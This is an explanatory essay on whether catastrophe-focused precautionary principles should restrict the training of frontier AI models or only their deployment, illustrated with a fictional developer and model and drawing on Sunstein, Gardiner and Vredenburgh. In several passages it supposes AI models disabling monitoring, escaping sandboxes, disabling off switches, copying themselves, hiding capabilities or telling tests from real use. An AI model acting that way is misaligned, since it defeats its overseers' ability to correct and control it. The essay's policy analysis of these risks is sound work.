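# Does Catastrophe-Focused Precaution Restrict Training Frontier AI Models or Only Deploying Them?

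## The stages of a frontier model's life and the question about precaution

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models by running a very large computation over text, images and other data, then refine, test, use and sell them. Many researchers and some governments think such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Precautionary principles are rules for acting on threats before the evidence is conclusive, and some apply only where the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible. Anyone who applies such a rule to AI has to decide what it restricts: training the model, testing it, storing it, letting the company's own staff use it, or releasing it to everyone else.

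These events can be months apart, and different people control them. To keep them distinct, this section uses a fictional company, Larkfield, and its fictional model, Heron, which follows a schedule that real developers would recognise.

### Heron from pretraining to release

Larkfield's staff first collect and clean the data. In January they start pretraining Heron, which takes ten weeks. Software shows the model an immense number of examples and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The European Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines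 and Meta won't sign code of practice*, date a model's lifecycle from "the start of the large pre-training run".

Larkfield's executives decide whether to begin training Heron. They know the budget and the model's planned size, but they have only forecasts of what it will be able to do. During the weeks of training, Heron can affect almost nothing. It predicts a piece of text, and the software scores the prediction without sending it anywhere else. Larkfield can stop training at any point and lose only money and time.

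That last point assumes that Larkfield also deletes what it has saved. Training software regularly saves a full copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure doesn't wipe out weeks of work. By March Larkfield holds dozens of checkpoints. Each is a working model that a thief could run or train further, though it is weaker than the final one. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, argues that a company can end the risks of internal use by stopping internal use, and the risks of public access by withdrawing access, but that stopping a training run leaves behind weights that somebody could steal. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible". This seems a little too strong, since Larkfield can erase its own weights as long as nobody has taken a copy. But it can't erase a copy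 it doesn't know about, and few companies would destroy something that cost so much.

In April the second part of the training run begins, and Heron starts to act. In reinforcement learning, software rewards the model for good results and adjusts the weights accordingly. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the computing systems behind such training, describes how a model reads files, calls tools, executes commands and observes the results, and how the record of each attempt feeds into the next update. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, for 122 training runs of coding agents in two weeks. That is about 25,000 sandboxes per run, far more than any staff could watch.

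What Heron can affect now depends on containment, the measures that keep a model under training or test from reaching anything outside its assigned environment. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a technical report on another model, describes running each task in its own small virtual machine, with limits on network traffic and with passwords and access keys kept separate, so that a fault in one task doesn't spread to the host computer or to other tasks. The executives' decision in January settled none of this, and the engineers who write the network rules make the important choices in April. If Heron picks up a bad habit, they can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but doing so can't undo a message it has already sent out through a gap in the sandbox.

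The word "training" misleadingly suggests a single stage. Early in training, the model is a text predictor with no tools, and a few months later it is an agent running commands in thousands of places at once. A precautionary rule might reasonably distinguish between the two.

Developers test for dangerous capabilities before training is finished, usually alternating between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Larkfield's testers check whether Heron can find flaws in software, help someone make a pathogen, or work for hours without supervision. Heron can still affect only the sandbox and whatever else the testers give it access to, such as the live internet. Larkfield can respond to a bad result by retraining Heron, delaying it or shelving it, but it is hard to know when a result is bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that tests before deployment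 don't reliably predict real-world risk, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use.

In June Larkfield's researchers put Heron to work. Such internal use means using a model for real work inside the company, before or without release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a guide for companies that must report on the risks of internal use, puts the typical internal period at weeks or months. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Internal use can also overlap with training. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used widely during the later stages of its development. Before that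 wide use began, Anthropic had set aside 24 hours for alignment testing, which checks for unintended or harmful aims.

Heron can affect far more at this stage. Stix and colleagues suggest that internal models could plausibly have access to computing clusters, the company's code, and even the weights and training process of their successors, possibly with fewer safeguards than the models customers use. They acknowledge that this involves speculation, because outsiders can see so little. Larkfield's managers decide who may use Heron and for what. They can switch it off in minutes, but tracing and reversing the code it has written would take much longer, and if Heron has generated training data for the next model, it will still have some influence on that model. California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to send the state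 a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

In September Larkfield gives limited access to outside evaluators and then to twenty client companies, and in October it opens Heron to the public. This is a hosted release, meaning customers send requests but the weights stay on computers that Larkfield or its partners run. Heron can now affect whatever its users connect it to. Larkfield can monitor requests, block accounts and withdraw the model, but it can't recall answers Heron has already given or undo what competitors have learned from them. In distillation, developers train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can spread capabilities even when the stronger model's weights remain secret.

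A year later Larkfield considers an open-weight release, which would let anyone download, run and modify the model's weights. The decision is entirely Larkfield's, but once the weights are published it has no control over them and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also strip out the safeguards more easily than they could in a hosted model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the gap in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and a stripped one widens as models grow, so developers who intend to publish should consider that gap when they choose a model's size. Larkfield chose its model's size before January, long before it had a model to test.

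### What counts as deployment

Much of the argument about precaution depends on what "deployment" means, and people use the word in two ways. In the narrow sense, Larkfield deploys Heron when it releases the model to people outside the company. SB 53 similarly defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, Larkfield deployed Heron when it gave its twenty clients access, but not when it gave outside evaluators access in September. In the wide sense, deployment is any use for real work, so Larkfield deployed Heron in June. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the wide sense, which covers both release to users and application to real-world tasks.

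New York's legislators have used both a broad and a narrow definition of deployment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. It barred large developers from deploying a model where that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under this definition, the bar covered ordinary internal use. The Senate's amended text of 2026 has California's narrow definition and separate provisions on internal use. But it also adds development to the list of activities that might lead to catastrophe. The 2025 version defined critical harm as harm from a developer's "use, storage, or release" of a model, while the 2026 version refers to catastrophic risk from "development, storage, use, or deployment".

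In the narrow sense of "deployment", the claim that catastrophe requires deployment is a substantive claim about the world. It means that Heron can't cause a catastrophe until Larkfield gives outsiders access. The claim would be false if, in July, Heron disabled the monitoring system while working on Larkfield's code and went on to cause a catastrophe.

In the wide sense of "deployment", the same disaster does not refute the claim, because the July work was already deployment. Almost no disaster would refute it, since a model that does damage is nearly always one that somebody was using. Two cases keep the claim from being true by definition. Heron might break out of a sandbox during training, when nobody had given it real work, or a thief might steal the weights and run them, which would be a deployment Larkfield never decided on. Stretching "deployment" to cover both cases would make the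 claim useless to a cautious company. The claim is appealing because it implies that careful people will get another chance to say no, and they would not get one in a breakout or a theft.

The claim "no catastrophe without deployment" is nearly impossible to refute in the wide sense. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that Larkfield may do as it likes until the October release, because that conclusion depends on the narrow claim, which requires evidence.

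### The rival answers

One answer is that training itself creates the danger, so a precautionary rule must restrict training. Before January there is no Heron to steal, misuse or lose control of. Once it exists, safety depends on many things going right for as long as anyone keeps the weights: security staff must keep out every thief, the sandboxes must contain the model, and managers must resist using it to speed up their own research. Competition makes it harder for managers to resist. Stix and colleagues argue that automating AI research could let the leading company pull further ahead, which gives each company a strong reason to use its best model internally. A pretraining run, by contrast, is a single large, expensive project that someone can forbid in advance.

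The opposing answer is that danger comes from later decisions, and that a company or government can place a gate before each one, a point the model may not pass until stated conditions are met. Stored weights do nothing until someone runs them with access to something that matters. Connecting Heron to the codebase, selling access to it and publishing its weights are separate acts. Larkfield can refuse any of them after seeing test results that didn't exist in January. Banning training would forgo both those results and Heron's benefits. Carmakers and drug companies already test before they sell, and METR accepts that this approach would suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption. Buhl and colleagues propose using safety cases at such gates. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer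 prepares it before a major decision, and a reviewer checks it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. They point out that an aerospace system is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. They think examining a finished model and finding no problem is not enough to call it safe to deploy. They also object to splitting off a separate "pretraining safety case", because choices at one stage shape the risks at others. Their objection applies most strongly to a single gate before release, but it also applies to any scheme in which each gate considers only its own stage.

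A middle answer is to allow training only if developers meet certain conditions beforehand. California's legislature passed a bill of this kind, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers to have safety and security protocols, and the ability to shut a model down, in place before they began training. METR also takes a middle position. Although it worries about the irreversibility of training, it doesn't call for a general halt in its essay. It asks companies to forecast their next models' capabilities, avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle, and secure their weights before they build stronger models.

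In practice, how much this answer differs from the other two depends on the conditions. If Larkfield only has to secure its servers and write a shutdown plan, Heron's training starts in January much as before. If Larkfield has to show in advance that no model of Heron's size could escape its sandboxes, it must prove something about a model nobody has built yet. Perhaps no developer could do that, and then the condition would work as a ban.

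## What the narrowed precautionary principles say

Most official statements of the precautionary principle cover far more than catastrophe. One of the best known, Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage". It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with a stronger statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. Under the Wingspread statement, any activity that threatens human health or the environment calls for precaution, and its proponents bear the burden of proof.

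The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) objected that strong versions like this are "literally paralyzing" because nearly every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk of harm. A rule against risky courses of action would therefore forbid nearly all of them. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of a country that burns less coal to slow climate change and relies more on nuclear power. A strong principle would forbid the coal because of the climate and the reactors because of accidents and waste. It would presumably also forbid going without the electricity, since hospitals need it.

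American courts have faced a smaller version of the problem. For years some appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable, which made them quick to halt projects. But they made an exception where halting a project would also do irreparable harm. For example, they would not close a logging road if that would stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests.

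Restricting the precautionary principle to catastrophic harm is meant to keep it from ruling out every option. Banning a pesticide may raise food prices and hurt people, but it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If only catastrophic harm counts, the principle will usually rule out only one option. Sunstein accepts that this fix fails when catastrophe is possible on both sides, as it may be with coal and nuclear reactors. Anyone who applies a narrowed principle to AI therefore has to check whether holding a model back could also contribute to a catastrophe.

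### Sunstein's principles for catastrophe

Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposes that regulators guard against the worst case whenever a catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians delay precautions without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. Third, risk, where we can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, differs from uncertainty, where we can't.

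The principle comes in weaker and stronger forms. In the weaker form, regulators multiply the size of a catastrophe by its probability and take the result seriously. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing ten million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year. In almost every year nobody dies, so voters see no problem, politicians get no credit for preventing a catastrophe, and the risk is neglected. The weaker form corrects for this neglect, but it gives catastrophe no weight beyond its expected harm, and it needs at least a rough probability.

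In the stronger form, regulators spend more than the expected loss, as a householder does when buying fire insurance. When they can't assign probabilities, they identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, this approach doesn't depend on how likely the catastrophe is.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein had already proposed a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for the most serious risks, as part of a replacement for the precautionary principle that also included close attention to costs and benefits. His principle is close to the stronger form just described. Under it, regulators facing potential catastrophes whose probabilities they can't estimate should choose the policy that removes the worst of the worst cases, after considering what that policy costs and whether it creates dangers of its own.

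### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

This worst-case reasoning follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applying the rule requires only a list of possible outcomes ranked from best to worst, without their probabilities.

The Encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would also do some harm to land animals that drink from the lake. Hansson assigns a value of −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the harm to the animals.

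| | The iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

(The Encyclopedia prints the top left figure as 5, evidently a slip, since its later calculation needs −5.)

Maximin selects doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Hansson thinks this is the precautionary choice. It is an odd sort of precaution, though, because maximin ignores probabilities and forgone gains, including the possibility that the iron would have saved the lake. A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each outcome with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. It selects adding the iron, which could turn out at most 5 points worse than the alternative, while doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse.

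Maximin is hard to defend as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while another yields 15 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Maximin selects the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If good conditions are 99% likely, that option has an expected value of 6.99, compared with 14.90 for the other.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner responded in 2006 by limiting when the rule applies. He took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for a theory of justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, maximin is plausible when:

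1. nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure;
2. the decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner calls the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. His everyday example is a family that insures its house, giving up money it would hardly miss to avoid a loss it couldn't bear.

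The lake case doesn't meet Gardiner's conditions, because maximin guarantees only an outcome no worse than a dead lake, and people care about doing better than that. Gardiner's principle therefore gives no reason to leave the lake alone, even though unrestricted maximin does.

The condition about gains also looks like the hardest to meet for AI, because companies and governments care a great deal about what stronger models could do, including for medicine. Jonathan Aldred, another writer on precaution, suggests that the condition could be met because some outcomes may be so bad that no gain can outweigh them. If human extinction is such an outcome, the condition can hold even if AI would bring large benefits. But this argument depends largely on a moral judgement, and people who reject that judgement will think that maximin doesn't apply.

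Gardiner believes that disputes over climate policy are mostly about whether his conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that his principle matches our intuitions even in the core environmental cases. It offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation as a better match, and argues that ranking such practices as weak or strong makes little sense. The paper may well be right about what people mean by precaution, but its objection is less damaging to Gardiner's conditions as an account of when maximin is defensible.

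A more practical challenge concerns the condition that probabilities be unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity-aversion does. Ambiguity-aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds, whereas risk-avoidance means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. If a developer could establish that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, Gardiner's principle would no longer apply, because there would be a reliable probability. A risk-avoidant regulator would still have a reason for special caution. The paper also shows how to modify worst-case arguments so that they give bad outcomes more weight without ignoring the other outcomes, which seems closer to how sensible people treat insurance.

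### Requiring a mechanism

Lauren Hartzell-Nichols, a philosopher who writes about climate change, proposes a catastrophic precautionary principle that doesn't depend on maximin. It applies to threats of severe harm to many millions of people. It doesn't require a precise probability, but we must understand well how the catastrophe would come about, and the conditions for it must be accumulating. Decision-makers should then try to prevent the catastrophe without creating new threats of catastrophe.

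She restricts remedies to answer the charge of paralysis. If the obvious precaution is itself catastrophic, decision-makers have to find another one. Her evidence standard suits climate change, where physicists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat and can measure the gases building up. It suits AI less well, because it is fairly easy to describe how a criminal might use a model's instructions to make a weapon, but much harder to describe in comparable detail how a model would escape human control.

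Philosophers including Neil Manson and Thomas Boyer-Kassem also discuss a simpler formula: if an activity could lead to catastrophe by some plausible mechanism, decision-makers should act to prevent it, even though nobody has fully established the causal link. How strict this is depends almost entirely on what counts as "plausible". Manson considers an extreme version, the Catastrophe Principle, under which the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify a ban. He argues that this principle refutes itself, because a person with some imagination can also describe how the ban could lead to catastrophe, and the principle would then prohibit the ban.

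David Resnik's version of the principle covers threats that are "plausible and serious". He requires scientific arguments for taking a threat seriously, so imagining one is not enough. According to the Encyclopedia, these arguments can appeal to the hypothesis's coherence, precision, simplicity or explanatory power, or to analogies and precedents. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, and he allows that a threat may be plausible even if we think it almost impossible that it will materialise. His standard can therefore be used when nobody can estimate the odds, but two well-informed people can apply it to the same threat and disagree.

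### Paying to keep a choice open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes a separate principle for irreversible harm, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he thinks they should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

An option is a right that the holder doesn't have to use. An investor might buy land with gold under it even though mining is too expensive, because it may become cheaper. Regulators acquire options too, though often by accepting delay or extra precautions instead of spending money. In a 1974 paper that Sunstein calls the most influential on the subject, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cutting.

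Suppose, for example, that logging a forest is worth 100, and leaving it standing is worth either 140 or 40, with equal chances. A survey next year will show which. The standing forest is worth 90 on average, so a planner who has to make a final choice today should log it. But a planner who can wait for the survey will keep the forest if it is worth 140 and log it for 100 if it isn't, which gives an average of 120. The planner should therefore be willing to pay up to 20 for the delay. This amount is the option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

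Fisher later stated three conditions for this to work: future costs and benefits are uncertain, that uncertainty could be reduced over time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. Waiting would be worth nothing if the planner could learn nothing from the survey, or if a felled forest could be restored at no cost.

Unlike the catastrophe principles, this principle doesn't require the possible harm to be enormous, though the size of the harm affects how much regulators should pay. Some irreversible changes don't matter at all. Sunstein gives the example of losing wisdom teeth, which is irreversible but doesn't call for special precautions.

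It can also be hard to tell which choice keeps more options open. The judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions early preserves the option to slow climate change more cheaply later, because greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time. But a power company that replaces its plants can't get the money back either, and some economists have concluded that uncertainty is a reason to invest less for now. Sunstein favors early action on climate because he thinks waiting would probably lead to greater losses. He doesn't think irreversibility settles the question without an estimate of the losses on each side.

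### Lost flexibility and unique loss

In one sense every loss is irreversible, since time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Sunstein thinks people who worry about irreversible harm have in mind one of two ideas that are more useful than this one.

One kind of irreversibility is lost flexibility, the idea behind option value. An investment in a factory is irreversible in this sense if the owner can't recover the money, even though nothing precious is lost. The owner has reason to be cautious before investing because he can no longer respond afterward to what he learns.

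The other sense of irreversibility is the loss of something unique. When a species of elephant dies out, people lose more than future choices, because money and substitutes can't replace it. An artificial watercourse wouldn't replace a wild river, even if it carried the same water. Sunstein adds that unique things aren't infinitely valuable and that people trade them off all the time. He also admits that this sense doesn't lead to any particular rule. It is mainly a reason for regulators not to treat such a loss as just another cost. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, also applies both ideas to public health, including the overuse of antibiotics.

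Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense of lost flexibility, because nobody can recall the copies. Irreversibility can also mean a unique loss, and human extinction would be one if anything is. Lost flexibility is the more useful idea for deciding when to restrict a model, because we can ask which later decisions each step would close off. The answer still depends on how we describe the step, particularly whether we judge one training run or a whole series.

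But flexibility isn't always worth having. Sunstein compares some regulators to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Regulators who expect to give in later to lobbying or short-sightedness may do better to bind themselves in advance. So the argument for delaying decisions about AI until there is more evidence depends on the people who get that evidence being free and willing to act on it.

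### The thing each principle restricts

The principles differ more in their evidence and remedies than in the harm they address.

| Principle | Harm that triggers it | Evidence it needs | What it restricts | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Harm, weaker form | Catastrophe, even if unlikely | At least a rough probability | A risk | Precautions in proportion to the expected loss |
| Catastrophic Harm, stronger form | Catastrophe | A possible worst case, with or without probabilities | A risk | Extra spending, as on insurance, or removal of the worst case |
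| Anti-Catastrophe | The most serious harms | Possible worst cases whose probabilities nobody can estimate | A risk | The policy that removes the worst case, with attention to its costs |
| Irreversible Harm | Serious harm that is impossible or very costly to undo | Uncertainty about the harm, with some prospect of learning more | A risk, especially from steps that close off later choices | Payment or delay to keep a choice open |
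| Gardiner's core principle | Unacceptable outcomes | A realistic threat without reliable probabilities | An option | The option with the least bad worst outcome |
| Hartzell-Nichols's principle | Severe harm to many millions of people | A well-understood mechanism whose conditions are accumulating | A threat | Prevention that creates no new threat of catastrophe |
| Plausible mechanism | Catastrophe | A plausible causal path | An activity | Preventive measures, up to a ban |

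These principles restrict an activity, a risk or threat, or an option, and none of them mentions making, testing, storing or selling a thing. Their inventors mostly had environmental problems in mind, where this omission often does no harm. A power station releases carbon dioxide as it produces it, so production and release don't need separate rules. But months can pass between the start of an AI model's training and its release. Anyone who thinks that a principle restricts training, or that it restricts only release, therefore has to argue for that reading.

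The case for restricting training depends on what the principle applies to. If it restricts activities, supporters need to show a causal path from training to catastrophe and say whether that path still counts when it depends on someone else's later decision to release the model. If it restricts risks, training and deployment matter only as points at which to intervene, and securing the servers might do as much good as banning the training run. If it compares options, the result depends on which options are included. "Train the model" may have a terrible worst case, while "train the model and destroy it if it fails a test" has a milder one. But the second option should be included only if the company would actually destroy the model and nothing could go wrong before the test.

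The US National Environmental Policy Act requires officials to study a project's environmental effects, and courts have insisted that they do so before making irretrievable commitments. In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, gave a psychological reason for stopping work until the study is done: officials are less likely to tear down a nearly completed project than one that has just begun. The same reasoning would support a duty to examine a model before a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, but it doesn't show that the company should then be forbidden to train it.

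### An international duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law that now applies beyond the environment, and the alarm among AI experts is enough to meet Rio's threshold of "serious or irreversible damage". They place AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute, and argue that this dispute does not justify waiting. They also base the duty on the right to life.

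The legal foundation is contested. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law it covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite both. A 2011 opinion from a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea supports their position. The chamber held that states must take precautions over seabed mining where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the evidence is insufficient. This standard is close to the plausible-mechanism formula.

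They treat Sunstein as a critic and quote his charge in *Laws of Fear* that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. They see the same charge behind the claim that safety rules would hold back AI and its benefits. This leads them to ask what role cost-benefit analysis should play when the harm might be extinction. Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle gives them part of a reply, because he designed it for the most serious risks and meant it to survive his objection to the broader precautionary principle.

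Their case for applying precaution to AI concerns its "development", but it would hold equally well whether a government licensed training runs or only inspected models before sale. The rulings they rely on don't settle which stage to restrict either. The seabed opinion concerned contractors' activities, which could include work at any stage. A European Union court, by contrast, described a duty to act on serious scientific information about "a relatively new product on the market", so a government that followed that wording could wait until release.

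Druzin and colleagues quote one rule that takes effect before training, the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. They quote it to show that the bill's drafters understood how hard shutdown might be, not to argue that precaution must begin with training. But their account of the danger suggests such an argument. If an advanced system might disable its off switch, copy itself elsewhere or hide what it can do, a safeguard introduced at public release could come too late. To justify restricting training on this basis, they would need evidence that a model could do these things during training.

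## Which act is judged: one run, one release or the whole series

Suppose a government adopts a narrowed precautionary principle that is triggered by a 1% chance of catastrophe. Larkfield's executives estimate that training Heron carries a 0.1% chance, and officials approve the run because that is well under the limit. They approve Heron's release, the training of its successor, and the models of every other company that applies for the same reason. If they grant 200 such approvals, each carrying an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%.

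### Two hundred small risks

If each of 200 decisions has a 99.9% chance of turning out safely, the chance that they all do is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 81.9%, which leaves an 18.1% chance of catastrophe. The cumulative risk passes 1% at the eleventh decision. The series as a whole therefore fails the government's standard by a wide margin, even though each decision meets it.

A principle's scope of choice is the unit it is applied to, such as one run, one release or all 200 decisions. *Time for caution* (Thoma 2022) argues that scope is a general problem for precaution, because risks that are serious and likely enough to trigger a principle typically build up over time. A principle applied to one moment at a time will miss them, so it has to constrain a person's decisions over a longer period. But Thoma thinks such a principle also invites people to delay precautions, because its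 threshold is vague and people tend to ignore risks they have already taken and survived.

Counting bygone risks greatly changes the total. Suppose companies have made 190 of the 200 decisions without a catastrophe. The remaining ten carry a combined risk of just under 1%, so an official who counts only future risks will approve them all. An official who always looks only ten decisions ahead will keep approving them indefinitely.

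It is often sensible to ignore past risks, since a danger that passed without harm can't hurt anyone now. But a limit on total risk only works if it includes the risks already taken. Anyone who finds a total risk of 18% unacceptable has to either count the risks that companies have already survived or set a much lower limit for each decision.

The 18% figure depends heavily on the risks of each decision being independent. Suppose instead that the 0.1% reflects a doubt about AI in general, so that there is a 0.1% chance that all such models cause a catastrophe and a 99.9% chance that none do. Then 200 decisions carry the same 0.1% risk as one. The truth is probably in between, because companies use similar methods and may repeat each other's mistakes, but they also put each model to new uses. However, 0.1% may be too low for the later decisions if each model is more capable than the last.

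The mismatch between single decisions and the series arises because some principles apply only above a threshold of likelihood. An official who weighs expected losses against expected benefits doesn't face it, at least in this simple case. If each decision's expected benefit is twice its expected loss, the same is true of the series, and the official approves both. Sunstein's weaker catastrophe principle, under which regulators take expected losses seriously, therefore leads them to much the same answer whether they apply it to one decision or the whole series.

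### Vredenburgh's application to AI

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Thoma's problem to AI in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Very roughly, her version of the precautionary principle is that decision-makers should not choose policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Each choice to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds a little to the total probability of human extinction, but no single choice adds enough to trigger the principle. Even decision-makers who know they are close to the principle's threshold have an excuse to carry on, because the threshold is vague and one more system doesn't seem to make a difference.

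If decision-makers consider a single choice, Vredenburgh thinks the principle will probably favour going ahead, since the risk is tiny and the benefits, for example to medicine or public services, are significant. If they consider all the choices together, it will probably favour caution. The principle doesn't determine which scope is correct, and decision-makers can't simply do what every scope recommends, because the scopes disagree. Vredenburgh concludes that culture and other outside factors will determine the scope by influencing how far ahead decision-makers look. Given how politicians have handled climate change, she is pessimistic about whether they will choose a scope that leads to a ban.

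She overstates one part of this. If a risk is too small to trigger the principle, the principle neither supports nor opposes building the system, so any reason to build it has to come from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. But the practical result is much the same, because companies will build it.

Vredenburgh also uses the distinction in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between decisive risks, which involve one abrupt disaster, and accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions build up until they cross a critical threshold. In her example of an accumulative risk, banks held less and less cash in reserve over decades of deregulation, and the system kept absorbing shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. With AI, the potential harm would grow as more institutions came to depend on it.

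Which acts belong in the series depends on the kind of danger. If the danger comes from many institutions relying on AI at once, we should mainly count deployments, and training matters because it supplies the models. If the danger is that some sufficiently advanced system causes a sudden disaster, the case for counting each training run is stronger. The dangers can also combine. In reply to Vredenburgh's discussion of their work, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that AI systems might slowly accumulate power and only then destroy humanity all at once.

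### Policies, series and budgets

Officials could try to solve the scope problem by applying the principle to policies instead of single decisions. They would then reject the policy "approve every model with a 0.1% risk". This works for a government that sets the rules for everyone, but not for a company acting alone. Suppose 20 companies make ten decisions each. Each company's policy carries a risk of just under 1%, so every company can truthfully report that its policy passes. Together they still make the same 200 decisions as before, with a total risk of 18%.

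The right scope therefore seems to depend partly on who is choosing. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, makes a similar point about machines that choose on people's behalf, such as self-driving cars. From the driver's perspective, it is natural to judge one risky manoeuvre at a time, but designers and regulators can control many cars and should consider their combined effect. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) adds that from the wider perspective we can ask which set of driving styles is safest for everybody, while an individual has to take other cars' behaviour as fixed. An AI company is in the driver's position with respect to its rivals, while a government that licenses all of them can consider their combined effect, as a designer can.

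Thoma argues that, from the designer's perspective, each car should be neutral about risk, because this almost certainly leads to better results over a great many choices. That reasoning relies on good and bad results averaging out. It doesn't carry over so easily to AI, because if one of 200 decisions leads to human extinction, the benefits of the other 199 won't make up for it.

Officials could instead judge the whole series, but it is hard to say where a series ends. If each decision carries a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, a little over 10,000 of them together will exceed the 1% limit. Almost any activity fails if the series is long enough, which brings back Sunstein's objection that strong precautionary principles forbid nearly everything. Judging the series also gives officials no way to choose which decisions to refuse. They could approve ten of the 200 and stay under the limit,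 but they would need some other reason for choosing those ten.

Officials also can't let companies decide which steps are judged together. A company whose release carries a 2% risk could split the release into four stages, each with a risk of about 0.5%, and pass at every stage.

The most workable solution is probably a risk budget, which sets an acceptable total risk and divides it among decisions. If the total is 1% and there will be 200 decisions, each can carry a risk of about 0.005%, a twentieth of what Larkfield's executives estimated for Heron. Alternatively, officials could approve ten decisions at 0.1% each and then stop. Either way, they would have to count past risks, since a company can't get back the part of the budget it has used.

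A risk budget could also cover a single model's whole life. If training, storage, internal use and release each carry a 0.3% risk, each stage is below a 1% limit, but together they come to about 1.2%. Larkfield could then bring Heron under the limit by improving whichever stage is cheapest to make safer, perhaps by spending more on guarding the weights and leaving the training run as it is.

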